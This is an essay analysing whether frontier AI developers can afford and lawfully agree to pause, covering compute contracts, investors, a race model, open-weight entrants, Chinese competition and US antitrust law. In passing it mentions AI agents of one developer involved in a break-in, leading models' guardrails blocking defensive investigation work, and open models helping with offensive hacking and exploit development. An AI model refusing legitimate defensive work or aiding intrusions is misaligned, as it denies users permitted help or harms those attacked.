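In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, as IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026) reports. At that rate, the capacity for the months of a two-month pause would cost $2.5 billion. The companies have since expanded the deal, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December, or $6.2 billion over two months.

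Anthropic owes the money whether or not it trains a model, so neither figure is the cost of a pause. A pause wastes capacity only if the chips used for the paused work can't be put to other good use.

Anthropic runs its computing capacity as one shared pool, and says that customers want more than it can supply. It doubled some usage limits for Claude Code, its coding tool, when it signed the SpaceX deal, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). If Anthropic paused training, it could use the freed chips to serve these customers or run safety research.

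Suppose half of the original $2.5 billion of capacity was used for training that the pause stops. If customers can use 60 percent of the freed capacity and safety researchers another 20 percent, only $250 million is left idle, a tenth of the first estimate. Revenue from customers can easily cover the cost of the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion using $2.4 billion of computing to serve paying customers, or nearly $7 per dollar of computing. Extra customers would cover the cost of the capacity they used even if they brought in only about a seventh as much per dollar.

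The estimate leaves out the delay to the next model, which is probably the larger cost. It also holds only for a short pause, because demand for an ageing model will eventually fall and leave more chips idle.

Fixed computing costs make such a fall in demand more dangerous. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and computing costs of 60. If it loses a fifth of its revenue and its costs fall in proportion, its surplus shrinks from 40 to 32. If the costs are fixed, the surplus shrinks to 20. The contracts therefore discourage a pause more when it might drive customers away than when customers would hardly notice it.

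Anthropic could afford two months of its SpaceX bill, which would come to $6.2 billion. thezvi calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October, about 21 times that amount. A two-year pause would be harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, while the company's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

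So far, the contracts have not prevented Anthropic from slowing down. It delayed pretraining its next model until January even though the SpaceX capacity was due to arrive in full in December.

### Buying from a rival

Either side can end Anthropic's computing agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice before January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, could then withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity within three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission it could easily shift the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

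SpaceX would lose a lot too. One unnamed customer provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. This mutual dependence may explain why Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, softened his view of Anthropic. He called it a threat to Western civilisation in February and said in May that its leaders had impressed him.

A supplier that owns shares in a rival has another reason not to harm it. Suppose Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and could take business worth 100 from it. Google would lose 14 on its shares, so it would gain only 86, and it might also sell Anthropic fewer chips. Shareholding can therefore slightly reduce Google's incentive to compete, but not Anthropic's, because Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google.

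There appears to be no public case of a cloud company cutting off a frontier developer to help its own models, but Anthropic is preparing for the possibility. UA.News describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic will lease computing equipment itself and have other companies provide the buildings, power and operations. The plan reduces Anthropic's dependence on competing cloud companies but increases its fixed payments.

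### When developers cut off their own customers

Model developers have already used their power as suppliers over companies that build on their models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude while OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive complained of getting less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to keep its limited capacity for long-term customers. In July, OpenAI's purchase fell through and Cognition bought Windsurf, after which Claude returned to the product.

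A similar dispute followed SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date. That gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, far more than Windsurf had.

Neither decision concerned a dangerous use of the models. A developer may have sound commercial reasons to refuse a rival, which could learn from the model's answers or from how customers use it. But the cases show that access can depend on who owns a customer. Developers could in principle use the same power to support safety by refusing customers that removed safeguards. Refusing a customer also risks retaliation. Anthropic would have much more to lose than OpenAI from cutting off Cursor, because Cursor's owner supplies so much of Anthropic's computing capacity.

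### Investors and share offerings

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors at that price are paying mostly for future growth, so even a short delay can matter to them.

If a two-month pause delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by two months, the company would lose about 1.6 percent of its value, or $24 billion, at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. That is almost ten times the $2.5 billion of SpaceX capacity in the earlier calculation. The estimate is too high for a pause that stopped only training, since existing products would keep earning money, but a developer that paused while its rivals continued could lose further value by falling behind them.

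Investors could also gain from caution. In the same example, they would break even on the pause if it lowered by about 1.6 percentage points the chance of a disaster that wiped out the company. Shareholders therefore have reason to consider that risk, but the harm a disaster would do to people outside the company remains an externality.

Anthropic's IPO provides some evidence of how investors react to a training delay. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, yet orders reached nearly seven times the number of shares available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The shares then opened at $111.50, Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. The delay evidently did not deter investors, though they might react differently to a longer pause or to one that let a rival take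 the lead.

Preparing to sell shares may have affected what Anthropic was willing to promise. thezvi thinks its prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and what Anthropic would give up for safety. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will not pace development on its own, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research. Such statements could make a later slowdown harder to explain to shareholders, though they may simply reflect the duty to warn investors about risks.

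Outside shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to go faster. A company controlled by its founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Investors can still sell their shares, and if that lowered the share price, raising money would become more expensive and employees' shares would be worth less.

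The money raised also makes a pause easier to afford. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Amodei said the stronger finances increased the company's resolve "to do the right thing", though he had an obvious reason to say so that day. OpenAI does not expect to list before 2027, so it may feel more pressure than Anthropic to show growth. But its pauses in August and September show that a company can slow down while preparing for an offering.

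### When dearer computing power makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how the price of computing power affects safety. Their model works as follows:

- Each developer buys computing power at a price r and divides it between performance (X<sub>p</sub>) and safety (X<sub>s</sub>).
- Performance is p = BX<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.
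- Safety is s = AX<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>p<sup>−θ</sup>. The chance that a developer does not cause a disaster is s/(1 + s).
- The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d.

The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of safety work produces.

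If a higher price leads a developer to halve both kinds of computing, it does less safety work, but its system is also weaker and easier to make safe. Safety changes by a factor of 0.5<sup>α − θβ</sup>, so it rises when θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether safety rises when identical developers choose their spending freely.

The table applies their formulas to two developers when the price of computing power doubles. Either developer can cause a disaster, α and β are both 0.5, and the developers lose only the prize if a disaster happens (d = 0). The other inputs give every case a 19 percent chance of disaster before the price rises.

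| θ | Share of computing used for safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises from 18% to 20% | Rises from 19% to 21% |
| 1 | Stays at 20% | Stays at 19% |
| 2 | Falls from 25% to 21% | Falls from 19% to 16% |

At θ = 2, the developers cut safety work faster than performance work, but the danger falls because their systems are weaker. At θ = 0.5, they protect safety work better, but the danger rises because they still do too little of it. The share of computing that a developer uses for safety can therefore be a misleading sign of how safe the developer is.

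Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely, in which case more expensive computing would improve safety. But they also cite research in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, which suggests that cheaper computing might sometimes improve safety instead.

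A price change that affects only one developer can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on θ. When θ is low, a discount for the stronger of two developers widens the gap between them and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. When θ is moderately high, the same discount can take pressure off the leader and let it spend more on safety. A supplier that gives its own AI division cheap chips could therefore have either effect.

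In the model, a large enough subsidy for one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. Smaller subsidies can increase the danger. The result also assumes that the developer cares only about winning a fixed prize. A developer that valued greater capability for its own sake might use the subsidized computing to go faster.

An investor who backs the more careful developer cannot assume that this makes the whole race safer. If one developer fears a disaster more than its rival does, subsidising it can lead the rival to cut corners to keep up. Subsidising the less careful developer is sometimes safer, because it no longer has to hurry and the careful one will not sacrifice much safety to catch it. The result is more intuitive when the developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If one thinks safety is trivially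 easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the other is better.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of inputs but did not prove them for all. The developers in their model cannot enter or leave the race, and they buy computing power at the current price. Anthropic has committed to much of its capacity years in advance, so a higher price in 2027 would mostly affect what it buys beyond those contracts. It has to pay for the contracted capacity either way, so using a chip for safety research means giving up whatever else that chip could have done.

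## New entrants and open-weight developers

High computing costs put pressure on existing developers, but they also keep some newcomers out. An *entrant* is a developer that reaches the frontier for the first time, or comes close enough to take customers from those already there. It took no part in any agreements among the incumbents, and it has little existing business to lose if a hasty release goes wrong. When an entrant arrives, each incumbent also has to trust one more company to show restraint.

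An entrant far behind its rivals gains less from rushing than one close to them. In the first section's example, skipping tests raises a developer's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points if it is four months behind, roughly half the gain it would get if it were level with its rival. An entrant that is far behind may still rush because it needs customers before its investors' money runs out.

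### One more party to trust

In the assurance version of the two-developer example, a developer did better by being careful if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to be careful. If it instead has n rivals, any one of which can spoil the outcome by being hasty, and each is independently careful with probability q, then the probability that they are all careful is qⁿ. This must be at least 2/3 for being careful to remain the better choice, so q must be at least (2/3)^(1/n).

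| Rivals | Trust needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 96% |

A single unknown company can make a developer much less confident that all its rivals will be careful. Suppose a developer has five rivals and is 95 percent sure that each will be careful. The chance that all five are careful is 77 percent, so the developer also finds it worthwhile to be careful. If an entrant arrives that is as likely to be hasty as careful, the chance that all six are careful falls to 39 percent. The developer would have to be at least 86 percent sure that the entrant will be careful for its own care to remain worthwhile.

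The 92 percent figure depends on both assumptions. If it takes two hasty rivals to spoil the outcome, the trust needed in each of five rivals falls to about 77 percent. If one enforced law means that all five are either careful or hasty, 67 percent is enough again, although an entrant outside the law's reach would bring back the problem. Formal models give different answers about whether more developers make a race more dangerous, partly because only some assume that a loser's mistakes can cause the disaster.

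### What four entrants promised and published

| Entrant | Safety promises | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Research on reliable and steerable AI; a promise to pause from September 2023 | Safety research, but not Claude's weights |
| xAI, 2023 | The Seoul commitments in May 2024; its own framework in 2025 | Weights of some older Grok models |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A voluntary Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 | Weights and a technical report for its R1 model |
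| Chinese open-weight developers, 2026 | Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 | Weights of leading models, in one case after a delay for safety tests |

The last group includes Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and the phone maker Xiaomi. Each row contains a promise that entrants signed, but these promises were voluntary. DeepSeek's promise did not stop it from publishing a model it could never recall.

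Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and wanted to show that a company could develop frontier AI carefully. By Anthropic's account, it had an early version of Claude in 2022 but chose to use it for research instead of releasing it. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and in November 2022 told staff to launch what became ChatGPT within weeks. The article relies on unnamed employees, and OpenAI also wanted to learn how people would use a chatbot. If the article is right, a rumour about an entrant founded to be careful led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner.

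Anthropic's entry may have raised standards as well. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was only one possible cause.

xAI's entry left fewer traces in what its rivals did. Elon Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and he announced xAI that July. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. OpenAI also tried to make entry harder. Reuters reported in October 2024 that it had asked its investors not to back five rivals, including xAI and Anthropic. No incumbent appears to have cited xAI as a reason for changing a release date or a safeguard.

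### DeepSeek and the promise of faster releases

R1 was a *reasoning model*, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open model of this kind. It came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* says R1 rivals OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

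Sam Altman's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of an incumbent citing an entrant. He called the new competitor "invigorating" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1, at a price per token 63 percent lower than that of its predecessor, o1-mini. But Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini had been through outside safety testing and would launch in about two weeks, so the release came roughly when planned. OpenAI also did not attribute the lower price to DeepSeek. Altman's remark is good evidence that he wanted OpenAI to look faster, but only weak evidence that the company cut its tests.

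The entry probably also affected OpenAI's attitude to open weights. Altman said that month that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, after delaying them for extra safety tests.

In April 2025, three months after R1's release, OpenAI added an exception to its safeguards for cases where rivals are careless, without naming DeepSeek. Google and Meta published frameworks in February 2025 that mentioned or allowed for other developers' conduct, but they already had a reason to publish then, because the Seoul signatories had promised to do so before that month's summit in Paris.

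Amodei responded to R1 by calling for tighter export controls on chips. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could already make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them.

### The open-weight developers of 2026

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that R1 attracted more admiration than business, whereas Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. It also describes companies competing for users by resetting usage limits, which helps customers without weakening any safeguard.

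Z.ai showed some restraint with GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find software vulnerabilities. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model, giving access only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI's and Anthropic's ongoing requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

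By late October, researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had even weaker safeguards. British and American government testers found that it helped with exploit development and offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

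An open model can also win users by refusing fewer requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests. The work was defensive, so those refusals were arguably mistakes, but the case shows how an entrant can make it harder for an incumbent to keep its safeguards.

These entrants did lead the incumbents to tighten one kind of safeguard, their defences against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. These defences protect Anthropic's business as well as slowing the spread of dangerous abilities.

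No incumbent appears to have said publicly that it loosened a safeguard because of GLM or Kimi. Kimi K3 may have come close to meeting the first condition of OpenAI's exception for careless rivals, but OpenAI does not appear to have used that exception. American developers were pausing some of their training that summer, even as the open models improved.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks.

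Epoch defined catching up generously. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if the model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag would be six months.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

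| Measure | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking, AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

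The two organisations used different tests, so the last two rows do not show that the gap widened over the summer. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. Its testers did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models and had not yet tested Kimi K3.

Epoch's general figure for the gap between open and closed models may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, the outside companies that host open models for private tests may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

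Epoch also counts only models with enough public results, and developers sometimes don't release their best models. If a closed developer delays releasing a finished model by four months, an open model can appear to narrow the gap without improving. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Forecasts of the gap have changed quickly. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought Moonshot could narrow it within weeks. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put the gap at up to nine months. It reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. A recent change in Artificial Analysis's method accounts for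 a little of that difference.

### Whether high costs keep entrants out

One analyst Colvin consulted in December 2025 could not see how a new company could match OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Another cited expensive computing power, scarce talent and complex regulation as obstacles.

The finances of the Chinese start-ups support this view. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts the combined annual revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's founder reportedly hoped to spend about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) within six months. These companies have no older business to pay for their models, so they need investors to keep backing them.

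High costs have not stopped these developers from selling models close to the frontier. One long run of AISI's network attack test cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A customer that does not need the best model can save a lot by accepting one from a few months ago.

The high cost of training therefore helps the leading developers stay ahead more than it protects their sales. Once an entrant publishes its model's weights, other companies can offer the model without paying to train it. The cost also does little to keep dangerous abilities scarce, because an entrant's model can reach a given level of danger without catching up to the leader's.

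### The argument from Chinese competition

Many American politicians argue that the United States cannot slow down because China would not. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). President Trump also opposed slowing down, saying that whoever wins AI wins (Chinese news site 观察者网, *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*, 2026).

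Amodei accepts slowing down among democracies, but only up to the size of their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. He says any agreement with China would need strict verification. He also wants to widen the lead through chip controls and defences against distillation, so that democracies have more room to slow down.

If Amodei is right, the leading developers can use the lag measured above to slow down. Suppose American developers together advance at 80 percent of full speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Americans would lose a fifth of a month of their lead each month, so a four-month lead would last 20 months and a six-month lead 30. After that they would have to speed up again or accept being overtaken. Restraint would therefore not be pointless, but a lead could not sustain it permanently.

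Chinese developers might also slow down if the leaders did, because they partly depend on distilling the leaders' models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that defences against distillation helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. The same defences slowed Moonshot, which began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

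If Chinese developers had less to copy and therefore moved at 90 percent of full speed, the four-month lead in the example would last 40 months instead of 20. Copying probably helps a follower catch up more than it helps it overtake, because a follower that has caught up has nothing better to copy. But Moonshot's switch to other sources suggests that one well-defended developer cannot do much to limit copying on its own.

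Limited access to chips also slows the followers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The rule lets the leaders slow down more before the followers catch up, at least until China can make enough chips of its own.

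Most safety rules would use up little of America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. A 2 percent loss would reduce that advantage to 9.8 times. The estimate covers demands such as testing, but not a long one-sided pause, which would reduce the lead far more.

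In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of GovAI doubts that any American lead would feel large enough. She writes that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they overrate several Chinese advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot use it for AI without more advanced chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Her point is a serious problem for Amodei's version of the argument, because if nobody can say how many months of lead are enough, pacing could be postponed forever.

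Chinese competition is a stronger argument against slowing down when the concern is misuse than when it is loss of control. If American developers slow down, they delay the point at which they might lose control of a more capable system, but they also give defenders less warning of what open models will soon be able to do. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use closed models to find weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A leading developer can preserve more of that time by giving defenders early access to a finished model and releasing it to everyone else later.

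### The objection that a slowdown protects the leaders

Chinese critics see the calls for a slowdown as a way to keep competitors out. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the state-run *Global Times* that the leaders wanted to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could absorb the cost of tests and audits more easily than later entrants. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily*, another state outlet, as comparing the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

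These outlets have a stake in the dispute, but some Americans agree with them. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which companies use regulation to protect themselves. He also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous.

Liu's point about costs holds up arithmetically. If tests and audits cost each developer $50 million a year, then on the revenue figures above they would take about 7.5 percent of an average Chinese start-up's revenue, but only 0.1 percent of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A rule can therefore favour incumbents even if the people who wrote it care only about safety. Requiring less of small or less capable developers would reduce the problem, but an entrant with few staff can still publish a dangerous model.

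The charge of hypocrisy against Anthropic has weakened since September, when *Global Times* pointed out that the company was buying more computing power and had not slowed its own work. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, which puts it at some disadvantage whatever its motives.

Amodei's aim of keeping the largest possible lead is harder to reconcile with an agreement that includes China. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager studied, the leader shared other discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. A slowdown that keeps China behind and offers nothing in return gives Chinese developers little reason to join, except the danger that AI poses to them. Some Chinese authorities take that danger seriously. *China Daily* called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and Chinese standards officials have said that AI needs monitoring because it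 may develop beyond human control.

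## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

The Chinese complaint that a slowdown would protect the leaders resembles a concern in American antitrust law, the law against agreements and conduct that restrain competition. Customers usually lose when rivals agree to hold back their products, and good intentions are often no defence. In 2026 the frontier developers moved towards such an agreement, mostly in public.

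### From an open letter to a common call

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nicholas Felstead, who studies antitrust as a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against it.

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter mentioned in the first section. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Amodei signed, and Fortune (2026) also lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta,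 and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The letter carried little legal risk because its signatories asked a government to act and did not promise to slow down. US courts generally protect such requests as lobbying, even when competitors make them together.

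Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposes three steps, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the others. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could reliably exploit software flaws might have to pass certain safety tests before its developer could continue. Developers could also limit computing power for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, verified limits would extend to non-democratic countries.

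Only the first step works without an agreement between rivals. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination would need government support, possibly including an antitrust waiver.

Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because rivals can defend talks about safety much more easily than an agreement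 about speed.

### The two tests under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two tests.

Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

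A few kinds of agreement are *illegal per se*, meaning a court condemns them without considering their effects or the reasons for them. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction, since the companies would be limiting the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce.

Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output in this way. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since they can build models without agreeing on a pace.

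The rule of reason might not help them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But the engineers also claimed to be protecting the public, so the developers would have to persuade a court that the size of the danger matters.

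### What the research statute covers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that qualifying projects fall under the rule of reason and that companies that lose a lawsuit pay only for the actual harm, whereas ordinary antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models, and an agreed delay of two months costs them 5 percent of their spending in that time. The actual loss would be about $830 million, but with triple damages the companies could owe $2.5 billion.

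The NCRPA defines joint ventures broadly enough to include experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so well-drafted safety projects could qualify. But the statute excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would probably not protect a pause. It also works best for formal projects that companies report to the government in advance, while researchers who discover a new attack may need to call a rival the same day.

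### Four kinds of cooperation

The table applies these rules to four things developers might do together. The placements are inferred from legal commentary and agency statements, not from court rulings on AI.

| Cooperation | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Usually lawful | Including prices, costs, customers or business plans |
| Joint testing | Probably rule of reason, with possible NCRPA protection | Revealing what an unreleased model can do |
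| Common safety standard | Probably rule of reason | Requirements that keep newcomers out or stop development |
| Limit on speed | Possibly illegal per se, and outside the NCRPA | A binding promise with penalties |

Threat information is legally the safest kind to share because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, addressed a similar case in 2014, when they announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing technical information about cyberattacks. In April 2026, after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models, the department's acting antitrust chief would not discuss that case. He said his division monitored collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

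Joint testing also has a precedent in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have feared closer scrutiny if they shared unreleased models. Testing by another developer would be most useful before release, when a model can still be fixed or withheld.

A common standard can protect both the public and the companies that write it. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may enter the market. Amodei's proposed checkpoints would set a standard and also limit speed, because a developer whose model failed the tests would have to stop.

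### Why a dependable pause is harder to defend

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should also pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, since section 1 applies only to agreements. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

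A court could treat the monitoring and penalties that make a pause dependable as proof that the companies had agreed to restrict output. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace because they can see and punish cheating. Vague public encouragement to slow down is legally safer, but it gives a developer little reason to trust its rivals.

The embedded evaluators raise a similar difficulty. Holland & Knight is right that a company can admit them without coordinating with anyone. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain pacing only if they learn about each other's internal progress. An evaluator who told OpenAI how far Anthropic's next model had advanced would pass on the kind of information that antitrust lawyers tell competitors not to exchange. An evaluator who reported only whether a company had stayed within a limit would reveal less.

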